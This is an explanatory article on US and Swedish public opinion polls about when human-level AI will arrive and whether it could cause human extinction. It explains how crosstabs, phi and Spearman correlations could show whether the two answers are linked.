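# Public opinion polls on when human-level AI will arrive and whether it could cause human extinction

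## What the polls ask and how a link between two answers is measured

Since 2018, polling firms, think tanks and university researchers have asked ordinary people when, if ever, artificial intelligence (AI) will match or surpass humans, and whether it could cause human extinction. Most of these polls took place in the United States, but one of the most detailed took place in Sweden. The polls are about human-level AI, meaning AI that does most or all tasks about as well as people do, although each pollster words the idea differently and some ask about AI that is smarter than people.

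In *US public opinion of AI policy and risk*, a report for the American think tank Rethink Priorities, Elsey and Moss (2023) point out that many concerns about AI may depend on how far people expect it to rival human intelligence. Someone who thinks nobody will ever build such a machine has little reason to fear it. Do the people who expect human-level AI soonest also think extinction most likely, and does the public connect the two judgments in the way AI researchers do?

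To tell whether the answers to two questions are linked, a reader needs a crosstab, which shows how the answers to one question divide among the people who gave each answer to the other. Pollsters more often publish toplines, which give the share of all respondents choosing each answer to one question. There are many toplines on AI but few crosstabs of when people expect human-level AI against whether they think it could cause human extinction.

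### Questions about arrival

An arrival estimate is a respondent's answer about when, or whether, someone will build human-level or superhuman AI. The most direct way to get one is to ask for a date. In March 2023 the British firm Public First (2023) asked 2,052 American adults when an AI "as smart as a human" was likely to appear, offering date bands from 2023–2029 to "after 2200". Of the respondents, 28% said it had already happened, 9% said it never would, and 17% did not know. Excluding the don't-knows, the median answer falls only just inside the 2023–2029 band, so a small shift in the sample would move it by a decade.

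When a poll asks for the date human-level AI will arrive, the answer is a best guess that doesn't show how sure the person is. Polls can avoid this problem by asking for the probability that it will arrive by a given date. The *Topline questionnaire* of a 2018 survey of 2,000 American adults asks for the percentage chance that "high-level machine intelligence" will exist in 10, 20 and 50 years. It defines the term unusually carefully, as machines that can do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median human at each. By contrast, Sentience Institute's *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* covers forecasts for artificial general intelligence, human-level AI and superintelligence from people who got no definition of any of these terms.

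Other pollsters ask only whether it will ever happen. Our World in Data's *Robots will surpass human intelligence in the future* (2026) reproduces the wording of a twice-yearly American tracker, in which respondents choose among statements that most robots are already more intelligent than humans, will be able to become so, or never will. YouGov, which runs that tracker, has also asked how likely AI is to "eventually become more intelligent than people", and one version, *Artificial Intelligence poll results*, includes the option "It already is". Someone who expects superhuman AI in 2030 can give the same answer to these questions as someone who expects it in 2130. Android Central's *Poll shows most Americans think AI will destroy humanity one day* describes an October 2025 poll for Yahoo that reversed the wording. It asked people how likely it was that AI would keep improving but never surpass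 human intelligence, so those who answered "likely" were doubting that superhuman AI would arrive.

Some surveys combine the forms. Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza (2025), in *When Will AI Transform Society?*, first asked Swedes whether AI would lead to machines that do all types of jobs as well as humans. They then asked those who said it would to pick one of six time bands, from under a year to more than 20 years. In *AI* (2026), YouGov asked Americans how AI would compare with professionals at 22 tasks "a decade from now". 64% expected AI to be at least equal to people at translation, and 25% expected this for complex ethical decisions. These percentages can't be used to work out how many Americans expect human-level AI by 2036, because the 25% and the 64% may or may not contain the same people.

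### Questions about extinction

An extinction estimate is a respondent's answer on how likely AI is to cause human extinction. A time-bound question sets a time limit, such as a stated year or number of years. Elsey and Moss used limits of 10 and 50 years. *What does the public think about AI?* (Dupont, Wride and colleagues, 2023), the report on the Public First poll, used 100 years. In April 2023, YouGov asked 1,000 American citizens how likely each of nine possible causes was to end the human race, with no time limit, and 44% said AI was at least somewhat likely to do so. Time limits can change the answers a great deal. In the same sample, 18% thought human extinction from any cause was at least somewhat likely within a decade, and 51% thought so for within a millennium.

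Many pollsters instead ask people how concerned they are. Elsey and Moss object that "concerned" could mean that the outcome is probable, that it would be terrible if it happened, or that the respondent is anxious about it. In the April 2023 poll, 44% thought AI was likely to wipe out humanity and 46% were concerned about it. The gap was much larger for an "act of God", which 62% thought likely to wipe out humanity but only 42% were concerned about, presumably because some people who thought it likely were not afraid of it.

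Agreement with a statement is a cruder measure. *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* reports the share of people who agree that AI is likely to cause human extinction, which combines those who are nearly certain with those who think it slightly more likely than not. It may also include people who agree with most statements in a poll. Answering habits like this, or like saying "likely" or "soon" whatever the subject, can make two answers correlate even when the beliefs behind them are unrelated.

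Other questions make people choose among causes of extinction. When Elsey and Moss asked for the single most likely cause, also in April 2023, they estimated that 4% of Americans would pick AI. YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) let people pick up to three causes, and 16% included AI. Neither figure conflicts with the 44%. A respondent who gives AI a 30% chance of ending humanity and nuclear war a 40% chance will pick nuclear war as the most likely cause, and the results won't record the 30%. Choices among causes are therefore a poor guide to people's extinction estimates, and a worse one to how those estimates vary from person to person.

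A conditional question assumes that human-level AI arrives and asks what would follow. The 2018 survey included one, which asked respondents to "suppose" that high-level machine intelligence could one day exist and to rate its long-run effect on humanity. The lowest rating was "Extremely bad, possibly human extinction". That option also covers disasters that leave survivors, so it is only a rough measure of whether respondents expect extinction.

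### Why the two answers might go together

Take any year T. The chance that AI causes extinction by then breaks up as follows:

P(AI extinction by T) = P(arrival by T) × P(extinction by T given arrival by T) + risk from weaker AI

"Arrival" means the arrival of human-level AI. The last term covers cases where human-level AI has not arrived by year T but a less capable system causes human extinction anyway, for instance by helping someone make a pathogen. That term is zero for anyone who thinks only human-level AI could cause extinction.

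Suppose two people agree about how dangerous human-level AI is but disagree about when it will arrive. Both see a 10% chance of extinction by 2035 if human-level AI arrives by then, and neither sees any risk from weaker AI. The first puts the chance of arrival by 2035 at 80%, and the second puts it at 20%. When asked how likely AI is to cause extinction by 2035, the first should answer 8% (0.8 × 0.1) and the second 2%. When asked how likely extinction would be if human-level AI did arrive by then, both should answer 10%.

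So a time-bound question builds in a link that a conditional question leaves out. In a population of people like these two, early arrival estimates and high extinction estimates would go together perfectly. That pattern would follow from arithmetic alone, so it would not be evidence of whether people regard early AI as more dangerous. Few respondents multiply probabilities in their heads while filling in a survey, however. The identity describes what a consistent person would answer, and real answers may be much less consistent.

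The strength of the built-in link depends on T. If the date moves from 2035 to 2123, both people might put 95% on arrival, which gives them the same extinction estimate, 9.5%, and removes the link. Something similar seems to have happened with the hundred-year question in the Public First poll, where low extinction estimates mostly did not come from doubts about arrival. Dupont and colleagues asked the respondents who had called extinction highly unlikely to explain why. Only 9% of them said that nobody would develop advanced AI in the next hundred years, while 53% thought other things were more likely to destroy civilisation.

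If a question about extinction has no deadline, people who say human-level AI will never come should give a low answer. This creates a built-in link between the extinction answer and whether people expect human-level AI at all, but not between the extinction answer and the year they expect it, such as 2030 or 2090.

A link can also reflect a real belief about danger. Somebody may think that AI arriving in three years would catch governments and laboratories unprepared, but that AI arriving in forty years would not. That belief raises the conditional probability itself, and a pollster would detect it by asking a good conditional question and recording when the person expects AI to arrive. Early arrival also produces a link because it leaves more years within a fixed period in which extinction could follow.

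### What toplines leave open

A within-person link means that people who give early arrival estimates also tend to give high extinction estimates. The overall results for each question are not enough to measure it. For example, if 600 of 1,000 people polled expect human-level AI soon and 400 call extinction likely, anywhere from 0 to 400 people could hold both views.

| Expect AI soon and call extinction likely | Soon only | Extinction likely only | Neither | Phi |
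|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 600 | 400 | 0 | −1 |
| 240 | 360 | 160 | 240 | 0 |
| 300 | 300 | 100 | 300 | 0.25 |
| 400 | 200 | 0 | 400 | 0.67 |

In every row, 60% of people expect AI soon and 40% call extinction likely. In the top row, nobody who expects AI soon calls extinction likely, and everyone else does. In the bottom row, everyone who calls extinction likely also expects AI soon. If the two answers were unrelated, 40% of the 600 people who expect AI soon would call extinction likely, the same share as in the whole sample, and the overlap would be 240.

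The last column is phi, the usual measure of correlation between two yes-or-no answers. With N respondents, of whom A give the first answer and B the second:

phi = (N × overlap − A × B) / √(A × (N − A) × B × (N − B))

Phi is zero when the two answers are independent, positive when they tend to occur together and negative when they tend not to. If 300 people give both answers, phi is 0.25. In that case, half of those who expect AI soon call extinction likely (300 of 600), compared with a quarter of the rest (100 of 400). Phi cannot reach +1 in this example because more people expect AI soon (600) than call extinction likely (400). Even if all 400 who call extinction likely also expect AI soon, 200 others expect it soon without calling extinction likely.

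The largest possible overlap between two groups is the size of the smaller one. The smallest is the sum of their sizes minus the size of the whole sample, or zero if that is negative. Two groups therefore have to overlap only when their percentages add up to more than 100%. In April 2023, for example, 70% of the YouGov sample thought nuclear weapons at least somewhat likely to end humanity and 67% thought so of world war, so at least 37% must have thought both. That minimum is not evidence of a positive link, because about 47% would have thought both if the two answers were independent.

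Real toplines on AI leave the link between the two answers about as uncertain as the invented ones do. In the tables from Public First, 56% said AI as smart as a human already existed or would exist by 2039. In the summary by Dupont and colleagues, 19% put at least a 10% chance on extinction within a century, or 26% of those with an opinion. With 56% and 19%, the overlap could be anywhere from 0% to 19% of the sample, and phi anywhere from −0.55 to +0.43. The tables break down the arrival answers by age, ethnicity, gender, region, education and party, which does not narrow the range much. The firm could have crosstabulated the arrival and extinction answers, since it had both in the same file and did check whether support for a new AI regulator varied with people's extinction estimates.

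Most arrival and extinction questions have more than two possible answers, so researchers often use the Spearman correlation. They rank respondents on each question, give tied people the average of the ranks they share, and then compute an ordinary correlation between the two sets of ranks. Suppose five people expect human-level AI in 2028, 2030, 2035, 2050 and never, and put the chance of extinction at 20%, 5%, 10%, 1% and 2%. Ranked from latest to earliest on arrival and from lowest to highest on extinction, they score 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 5, 3, 4, 1, 2, which gives a Spearman correlation of 0.8. Because only the order counts, the method suits answers such as "somewhat likely", which have an order but no fixed size, and "never" can rank after every date. "Don't know" can't be ranked, so researchers leave those respondents out. If a researcher codes arrival as the number of years to wait, the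 correlation is negative when people who expect AI sooner tend to think extinction more likely. For two yes-or-no questions, the Spearman correlation equals phi.

The public links the two judgments as experts do only if the correlation between arrival and extinction estimates has the same sign and roughly the same strength among ordinary people as among AI researchers who answered comparable questions. The two groups could still disagree completely about the dates and the probabilities.

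When there is no crosstab, a group difference, which is a gap between the averages of two groups, can suggest a link between two answers. Two polls from spring 2023 provide an example. In the Public First tables, 62% of people aged 18 to 24 thought human-level AI already existed or would by 2039, against 46% of those aged 65 and over. In the YouGov poll a month later, 60% of adults under 30 were at least somewhat concerned about AI ending humanity, against 30% of the over-65s. Younger people expect it sooner and worry more on average, but this doesn't establish that the individuals who expect it sooner are the ones who worry more.

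Age differences alone would produce only a very weak link between expecting AI soon and worrying about it. If a sample has equal numbers of young and old people, with those percentages, and the two answers are unrelated within each age group, the phi for the combined sample is about 0.05, even though the age gaps are 16 and 30 points. A negative link within each age group could easily outweigh this. A researcher who wants to measure the within-person link needs individuals' answers, and preferably a check on whether the link holds among people of the same age.

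### Samples and weights

The people who answer these polls only approximate the public. In a probability sample, researchers draw people at random from the whole population, so everyone has a known chance of selection. In an opt-in sample, people volunteer, usually by joining an online panel that pays a little for each survey. YouGov uses its own opt-in panel and picks members to match a random sample from a large government survey. Elsey and Moss recruited through the website Prolific, paying £0.75 for about five minutes. The Swedish survey is the exception, because Fors Connolly and colleagues invited a random sample of 4,046 adults.

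Pollsters then weight the responses, counting some respondents more heavily than others so that the sample matches the population on traits such as age, education and past vote. In the August 2025 poll by YouGov, weights ran from 0.052 to 5.115, so one respondent could count for about a hundred times as much as another. Weighting also reduces precision. The margin of error for the poll's 1,128 respondents was 3.8 points, compared with 2.9 for an unweighted random sample of that size. Sometimes weighting hardly changes the results. In the *Topline questionnaire*, it changed the share of respondents giving each answer to the question about the long-run effect of machine intelligence by less than a point.

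Elsey and Moss used a more elaborate method, multilevel regression and poststratification. They modelled how answers varied with age, education, party and other traits, predicted the answer for each combination of traits, and averaged the predictions according to how common each combination is among American adults. This gives better estimates of overall opinion when the sample is unrepresentative. The method alone doesn't show how the same person's two answers are linked, so they had to estimate that separately from the individual answers.

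No such method can correct for a difference that the weighting traits don't capture. Interest in AI is the most likely example. In April 2023, 63% of people who used AI tools at least somewhat often were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of those who never used them, and YouGov did not weight by AI use. A panel with too many enthusiasts would therefore overstate concern. But Elsey and Moss found that people who used the internet less tended to be more concerned, and that weighting for internet use barely changed their estimates, so the direction of any error is uncertain. Random selection doesn't remove the problem either, because people can decline. Of the 4,046 Swedes who received an invitation, 1,026 completed the survey, and people with no interest in AI may well be over-represented among the rest.

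## Two American surveys with short forecasts, 2018 and 2023

Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe designed the 2018 survey on "high-level machine intelligence" for the Center for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research group then at the University of Oxford. YouGov surveyed 2,000 American adults for them in June 2018. In 2023, the Sentience Institute, an American think tank, asked 1,099 adults similar questions in a supplement to its Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey. People in both samples expected human-level AI soon, and many thought AI could end humanity. Each team has both answers from every respondent and could calculate how they correlate, but neither has published the result.

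### Forecasts in 2018

Zhang and Dafoe's definition required a machine to perform as well as the median human on almost every economically relevant task, so a machine could meet it without matching the best human at anything. They told respondents that these tasks include asking the "subtle common-sense questions" a travel agent might ask, and that they should ignore jobs closed to machines by law or custom, such as jury service.

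GovAI published the chances that respondents gave for 10, 20 and 50 years ahead in seven bands, shown here as percentages of the whole sample:

| Chance given | In 10 years (2028) | In 20 years (2038) | In 50 years (2068) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 5% | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 5–20% | 8 | 3 | 2 |
| 20–40% | 15 | 6 | 3 |
| 40–60% | 20 | 17 | 10 |
| 60–80% | 21 | 18 | 12 |
| 80–95% | 11 | 22 | 14 |
| Over 95% | 7 | 18 | 41 |
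| Don't know | 13 | 14 | 16 |

GovAI's *High-level machine intelligence*, the chapter of the survey report on these questions, gives median forecasts of 54% by 2028, 70% by 2038 and 88% by 2068. These are less precise than they look, because the 70% and 88% are just the midpoints of the bands that the middle respondent chose. No band has a midpoint of 54%, and among people who gave a forecast for 2028, the middle one chose the 40–60% band, which would make the median 50%. The chapter's figures count all 2,000 respondents, and the mean forecast was also 54%, so GovAI probably assigned the mean to everyone who didn't know, and the middle respondent was then one of them.

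Giving 13% of the sample an average forecast they never made would be harmless in a summary, but it would pull any correlation with that forecast towards zero. A researcher looking for correlations should leave those people out.

GovAI also combined the forecasts using a method from a survey of AI researchers. It fitted a smooth curve to each respondent's three probabilities and averaged the curves. The average curve reached 50% in 2026, eight years after the survey.

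The short forecasts don't seem to depend on one unusual definition. In July 2017, GovAI ran a pilot on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. It asked about "human-level AI", defined as computer systems that can operate with the intelligence of an average human being. The median forecasts were a 44% chance by 2027, 62% by 2037 and 83% by 2067. The sample was different, so the ten-point gap between 44% and 54% is weak evidence about the effect of the wording, but both groups thought human-level AI more likely than not within twenty years.

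Some respondents can't have thought much about their forecasts. Before weighting, 29 people put the chance that the machines would exist in 2038 below 5%, and 46 put the chance for 2068 below 5%. At least 17 people therefore put the chance below 5% for 2068 without doing the same for 2038, which makes sense only if they expected the machines to arrive and then disappear. Careless answers like these add noise, which usually makes a correlation look weaker than it is.

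The 2028 forecasts are the most useful of the three for measuring a link because they are well spread out, with 27% of the sample below a 40% chance and 39% above 60%. In the 2068 forecasts, two in five respondents are in the top band, which groups people who expected the machines in 2025 with people who expected them in 2060.

### Expected harm in 2018

When Zhang and Dafoe asked about the long-run effect of human-level AI on humanity, 34% of respondents expected it to be bad, including 12% who chose "Extremely bad, possibly human extinction" (14% if the don't-knows are excluded). Another 27% expected it to be good, including 5% who chose "Extremely good", while 21% were neutral and 18% did not know.

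The question about outcomes began "Suppose that high-level machine intelligence could be developed one day", so expecting the machines early did not by itself imply a worse outcome. If people who thought the machines were likely by 2028 still expected worse outcomes, they may have thought there was too little time to prepare, or some other trait, such as a general gloom about technology, may have influenced both answers.

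The difference between the two answer scales also helps. Forecasts ran from unlikely to likely and outcome ratings from good to bad, so a habit of calling things likely would raise someone's forecasts without worsening their outcome rating. In this respect, the 2018 data are better suited to the question than most later data.

Their one serious weakness is that respondents had to choose a single rating. Someone who saw a 30% chance of extinction and a 70% chance of great prosperity may well have chosen "On balance good". The rating measures whether people expect high-level machine intelligence to turn out well or badly overall, which is only loosely related to how likely they think extinction is.

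A single correlation could also miss a pattern in which enthusiasts and pessimists both expect the machines soon, while people with milder views expect them later. A table of the average forecast among people who chose each of the five ratings would show any such pattern, and would be simple to make from the individual answers.

### The correlations GovAI published

GovAI reports a correlation of 0.69 between how good an outcome people expected from high-level machine intelligence and how much they supported developing it. Random answers would not correlate this strongly, so most respondents must have had some real attitude in mind when they rated the outcome. GovAI also reports a correlation of 0.61 between support for developing AI in general and support for developing high-level machine intelligence.

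The chapter does not report the correlation between forecasts and expected outcomes. Neither does GovAI's *Appendix C*, which breaks the forecasts down by demographic group and compares expected outcomes with support. Calculating the correlation would have taken the same few lines of code as those two analyses, and no later publication appears to report it.

It is tempting to reach the answer indirectly, through support. Suppose further analysis showed that people who expect the machines soon are also keener on building them. Since the keen expect good outcomes, perhaps people who expect the machines soon do too? Correlations don't chain together like this unless they are very strong. If a, b and c are three answers, and r(a,b) and r(b,c) are known, then r(a,c) can lie anywhere in this range:

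r(a,b) × r(b,c) ± √((1 − r(a,b)²) × (1 − r(b,c)²))

The correlation between support and expecting a good outcome was 0.69. If the correlation between early forecasts and support were 0.3, a figure invented for illustration, the correlation between early forecasts and expecting a good outcome could be anywhere from −0.48 to +0.90.

The individual answers would show quite precisely whether respondents' forecasts were correlated with their ratings of the outcome. Of the 2,000 respondents, 1,743 gave a forecast for 2028 and 1,649 rated the outcome, so between 1,392 and 1,649 did both. With that many people, a correlation as small as about 0.05 would be distinguishable from chance, though allowing for weights would raise that threshold slightly.

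Other questions in the survey could show how much its likelihood estimates reflect a habit of giving high or low answers whatever the question. GovAI asked part of the sample how likely various global risks were. "Harmful consequences of AI" averaged 45%, tied for the lowest of 15 risks, while natural disasters averaged 69%. A researcher could correlate each of these two ratings with the forecasts of high-level machine intelligence by 2028. If the two correlations were about equally strong, the one with harm from AI would probably be mostly due to habit.

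### Computing and engineering graduates

In the 2018 survey, the 195 respondents with degrees in computer science or engineering thought human-level AI was less likely to arrive by each date than the other 1,805 did. Their mean forecast for 2028 was 48%, against 55% among the others. The gap narrowed to 67% against 71% for 2038, then widened to 69% against 81% for 2068. These graduates' mean rose by only two points between 2038 and 2068, which suggests that a fair number of them doubted it would ever arrive.

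A mean forecast from 195 people has a margin of error of roughly four points before weighting, so the gaps for 2028 and 2068 are unlikely to be due to chance. But they are small compared with the disagreements among people with the same education. Even the 12-point gap for 2068 corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.14 between having such a degree and the forecast, so degrees account for about 2% of the variation in forecasts.

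GovAI doesn't give the graduates' outcome ratings, so it is unclear whether they also expected less harm. It does report that people with experience of computer science or programming were more supportive of building high-level machine intelligence, by about a third of a standard deviation after controlling for demographic traits. But they are a different group from the graduates, and having a computing or engineering degree made almost no difference to support once the same analysis accounted for programming experience. The claim that technical people expect the machines later and fear them less would therefore combine results about two different groups.

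### Guesses without definitions in 2023

The Sentience Institute asked about arrival much more loosely. *Public Opinion on AI Safety* (Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis, 2023) describes its survey, which ran from May to July 2023 and drew respondents from several commercial panels. The sample matched the census closely on age, gender, region, ethnicity, education and income, so weighting reduced precision very little (the 1,099 respondents gave the same precision as an unweighted sample of 1,082).

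The survey asked people to guess how many years from now "the first artificial general intelligence will be created", then asked the same about the first "human-level AI" and the first "artificial superintelligence". Pauketat and colleagues left all three terms undefined because they wanted people's responses to the words themselves. *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (2024), a paper on the AIMS surveys, reports median guesses of 2 years for artificial general intelligence, 5 for human-level AI and 5 for superintelligence. Five years from 2023 is 2028, the year to which the 2018 sample had given roughly even odds.

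That order is strange, because specialists mostly use "artificial general intelligence" and "human-level AI" to mean much the same thing, and reserve "superintelligence" for systems far beyond people. With those meanings, the first two medians should be close together and the third should be later. Many respondents may have taken artificial general intelligence to mean AI in general, or a slightly better version of the chatbots that had been in the news since the previous winter. Some already thought highly of those chatbots, and a shorter summary of the survey, also titled *Public Opinion on AI Safety*, reports that 10% of people thought ChatGPT was sentient.

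The tie between human-level AI and superintelligence is harder to interpret. People may not have distinguished the terms, or they may have expected one to follow the other within months. The tie could also arise because each median leaves out everyone who thought that technology would never arrive. For example, five people might expect human-level AI in 2, 3, 5, 15 and 30 years. The first three might expect superintelligence in 4, 5 and 8 years, and the other two might say it will never come. Both medians would be 5 years, although all five people think superintelligence will take longer than human-level AI or never arrive.

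Excluding people who answered "never" also makes all three medians shorter than the typical American's forecast. But in the 2018 survey, sceptics could give a probability near zero and still be counted in the median.

If the terms confused people, the human-level AI guess is the best of the three for testing a link between early dates and perceived risk, because the term is roughly self-explanatory. Confusion could also create a link where none exists. People who follow AI closely may give later dates, as the computing graduates did in 2018, and also see less risk. Early dates and high perceived risk would then be correlated because both are more common among people who know little about AI.

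### The extinction questions in 2023

The AIMS supplement had two questions on extinction. One asked how much people agreed that "AI is likely to cause human extinction", and 48% agreed. The other, copied from YouGov's April 2023 poll, asked how concerned they were about "the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth", and 52% were at least somewhat concerned. The figure in YouGov's poll was 46%, but that poll used a different panel and didn't surround the question with others about AI risk.

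The 48% is a share of respondents who gave an opinion on the statement, while the 52% is a share of all respondents. The answer options for the statement were three degrees of agreement, three of disagreement and "no opinion". If, for example, a tenth of the sample had no opinion, 43% of all respondents would have agreed with the statement, and the gap between the shares who believed it and who were worried would be nine points instead of four.

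Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025) analyse the same data in *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* but describe a scale from 1 to 7. They most likely placed "no opinion" at 4, between disagreement and agreement. The extinction statement averaged 3.86 on that scale, slightly towards disagreement. Its standard deviation of 2.03 is large for such a scale and leaves much variation that forecasts might explain.

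Because the statement has no deadline, agreement with it is logically linked to whether people expect human-level AI at all, but not to the date they give. A researcher should therefore calculate the correlation twice, once with people who answer "never" ranked after every date and once without them. If the correlation appeared only in the first calculation, it would mean that people who rule out human-level AI also tend to rule out extinction by AI, and that the date people give is hardly related to their view of the statement.

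Question order may also have affected the correlation. Pauketat and colleagues asked for forecasts after questions about risk and safety, which included statements about extinction and about banning AI smarter than humans. Someone who had just agreed that AI was likely to end humanity might have felt some pressure to give an early date. That would strengthen the correlation without showing much about what people believed before the survey.

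A general tendency to agree with statements looks like a smaller problem here. The survey included one statement supporting government regulation that slows AI development and another opposing it. On a scale from 1 to 7, a perfectly consistent person's two scores add up to 8. Bullock and colleagues report averages of 4.90 and 3.40, which add up to 8.30, so respondents agreed too readily by an average of about 0.15 points per statement. Some individuals may have done so much more, but the averages don't show how many.

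### What researchers have done with the AIMS data

Pauketat and colleagues discuss short timelines and strong perceptions of AI risk under a single heading, but these are separate toplines and may not describe the same people. About half of those who gave a date expected human-level AI within five years, and about half of those with an opinion agreed with the extinction statement. Because both shares are so close to half, the toplines are consistent with almost any correlation (phi) between the two views, from −1 to +1.

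The report includes a chart of correlations, though not for the date forecasts. Belief in existential risk, a sense of personal and national threat, and caution about AI development are positively correlated. People who score high on these measures tend to trust AI less and to care less about how others treat AI.

The models in Bullock and colleagues also omit the forecasts, although these were in the same file, so the paper does not examine whether people who expect AI sooner also want it slowed or banned. It averages the extinction statement with three others, on possible harm from AI to the respondent, to people in the USA and to future generations, and uses the average to predict support for regulation. After controlling for trust and demographic traits, a rise of one standard deviation in perceived risk goes with a rise of 0.49 standard deviations in support for slowing AI development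 and 0.59 in support for bans, which are large effects for a survey of this kind.

A researcher should analyze the extinction statement on its own, because a link between early dates and the four-item average could reflect a broad fear of AI that has little to do with extinction. The average can't separate the two, since people tend to answer the four items similarly. Its Cronbach's alpha, a measure of how consistently people answer a set of questions, is 0.88, which implies a correlation of about 0.65 between a typical pair of items. Most people who think AI will cause extinction also think it may harm them personally. In the same paper, people with more exposure to AI, through using it or following news and stories about it, perceive slightly less risk (a correlation of −0.11). Given the possible confusion over terms, the controls should include exposure.

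In *World Making for a Future with Sentient AI*, Pauketat and Ladak regressed Americans' forecasts about a future with sentient AI on several attitudes, including how threatening people find current AI. They report that political orientation, the tendency to anthropomorphise and the tendency to see minds in machines had significant effects on every forecast, but they don't list perceived threat among these. This is weak evidence against a strong link between when people expect human-level AI and how likely they think extinction is, because the survey measured forecasts about sentient AI and feelings of threat instead.

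The data for the 2023 supplement are public, so anyone could run the missing analysis. The Sentience Institute did not repeat the supplement. The next wave of AIMS, in November and December 2024, returned to the main survey's questions about when AI will be sentient and whether it threatens people. AIMS defines sentience as the capacity for good and bad experiences, such as happiness and suffering. A machine could have either this capacity or the ability to do most human jobs without the other, so a date for sentient AI is a poor substitute for an estimate of when human-level AI will arrive.

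The 2024 wave is more useful for comparing samples. *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) compares answers to the same questions from 1,099 people on the usual panels and 1,510 on Prolific, the website that Elsey and Moss used for their polls. The Prolific respondents were much more familiar with AI, and 64% had held a conversation with an AI, compared with 29% of the panel sample. They also found AI less threatening, by 0.3 of a point on a seven-point scale. Differences in demographics and experience with AI did not explain the gap. Given those differences, the Prolific sample should have found AI slightly *more* threatening, so weighting on such traits would probably not correct the average. But if everyone on Prolific rated the threat 0.3 of a point lower than similar people elsewhere, the average would be wrong while the correlation between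 their threat ratings and their forecasts would stay the same.

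## Rethink Priorities' polls of 2023

Rethink Priorities surveyed Americans about AI risk three times in 2023, each time through Prolific. In April, Elsey and Moss asked how likely AI was to surpass people and how likely it was to cause extinction. In June, they asked for the chance of extinction as a percentage. A third survey asked people who didn't think extinction risk from AI should be a global priority to explain why. Only the April poll reports the same people's answers on both AI surpassing people and extinction, but the third survey comes closer to showing how people reason from one to the other.

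The research group AI Impacts cautions that Rethink Priorities and several other organisations that poll on AI may have an agenda. But the April questionnaire doesn't seem slanted towards alarm. Elsey and Moss told people that some technology leaders wanted a pause in AI research and others did not. They estimated support for a pause at 51%, compared with about 60% in YouGov's polls that month.

### Superhuman AI and extinction in April 2023

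The April poll included 2,444 adults who passed two attention checks. The invitation described it only as a survey about current attitudes, so people couldn't have joined because AI interested them. Elsey and Moss adjusted the answers using multilevel regression and poststratification, so their published percentages are estimates for the whole adult population.

Rethink Priorities estimated that 67% of adults thought it at least moderately likely that AI would ultimately become more intelligent than people, including 40% who thought it at least highly likely. Another 15% thought it not at all likely. Only 9% thought it at least moderately likely that AI would cause human extinction within 10 years, and 22% within 50 years.

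The first question is about whether AI will surpass people, not when, so the poll can't show whether respondents who expect superhuman AI sooner see more risk. It can only show whether those who expect it at all see more risk than those who doubt it.

In the topline results, 67% of adults expected superhuman AI, and 22% thought AI was at least moderately likely to cause human extinction within 50 years. At least 45% of adults therefore held the first view without the second, which is at least two-thirds of those who expected superhuman AI. The two views could still be fairly strongly correlated. If everyone in the 22% also expected superhuman AI, a third of those who expected it would think extinction at least moderately likely, compared with none of the other adults, and the phi coefficient would be 0.37. If nobody held both views, phi would be −0.76.

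The two questions cover different time frames, which probably weakens the correlation between them. Someone who is certain that superhuman AI will arrive in 2150 and kill everyone should give the highest answer to the first question and the lowest to both extinction questions.

Elsey and Moss also checked whether people were hiding their views. They asked respondents what share of the population thought extinction by AI at least moderately likely within 10 years, on the theory that people may attribute to others an opinion they are embarrassed to admit. The average guess was 18% and the median 13%, both above the 9% who said they thought so themselves. Some people could have understated their own expectations or overestimated other people's, and the results fit either explanation.

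### The effect of a time limit

The same people answered the 10-year and 50-year questions on the same scale, so the rise from 9% to 22% is good evidence that the time frame affects people's answers. Anyone who thinks extinction moderately likely within 10 years should think it at least as likely within 50. If everyone answered consistently, 13% of adults thought extinction at least moderately likely within 50 years but not within 10.

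This 13% could have given their answers without expecting dangerous AI to arrive after 2033. For example, someone might think that human-level AI already exists and has a 5% chance of causing extinction in each decade that humanity survives. The chance over five decades would then be 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%, so this person could reasonably call extinction "slightly likely" within 10 years and "moderately likely" within 50.

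YouGov's question from the same month had no time limit, and 44% of respondents thought AI was at least somewhat likely to end the human race, twice the 22% in the 50-year question. Elsey and Moss suggest that some of YouGov's respondents may have been thinking of the very distant future. YouGov's figures make this plausible, because the share who thought humanity was likely to end from any cause was nearly three times as high for the next millennium as for the next decade.

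But the deadline probably doesn't explain the whole gap. If it did, about a fifth of Americans would have to think AI is likely to cause extinction, but only after 2073. In the Public First poll a month earlier, more than half of respondents thought human-level AI already existed or would by 2039, at least 34 years before the 50-year limit. Some people may expect a long delay between human-level AI and disaster, but probably not a fifth of the population.

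Different answer options probably explain part of the gap. Someone who saw a small but real chance of extinction could choose "slightly likely" in Rethink Priorities' poll and would not count towards the 22%. The same person might well have chosen "somewhat likely" in YouGov's. The two firms also used different panels, and YouGov had already asked its respondents about the end of humanity in general. A better test of the deadline's effect would randomly split one sample, give both halves the same answer options, and mention the deadline to only one half.

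A survey of 2,778 AI researchers, described in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), used a similar design. Each participant received one of three questions about extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. One version asked about future AI advances with no deadline, and another added "within the next 100 years". IFLScience reports that the typical answer to both was 5%. A hundred years may be long enough to include nearly all the risk that researchers foresee, so a limit of 10 or 50 years could still have an effect. The result suggests that a deadline lowers estimates only when people expect a good part of the danger to come after it.

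### Worry is not likelihood

YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 American adults on 3 April how concerned they were that AI could end humanity. Of these, 19% were very concerned, 27% somewhat concerned, 23% not very concerned and 17% not at all concerned, while 13% were not sure.

Because "concerned" is ambiguous, as Elsey and Moss say, one person could honestly give opposite answers. Someone who gives extinction a 1% chance, thinks it would be the worst event in history and doesn't feel anxious about it could answer "not at all concerned" when thinking of the probability or their own anxiety, and "very concerned" when thinking of how bad extinction would be.

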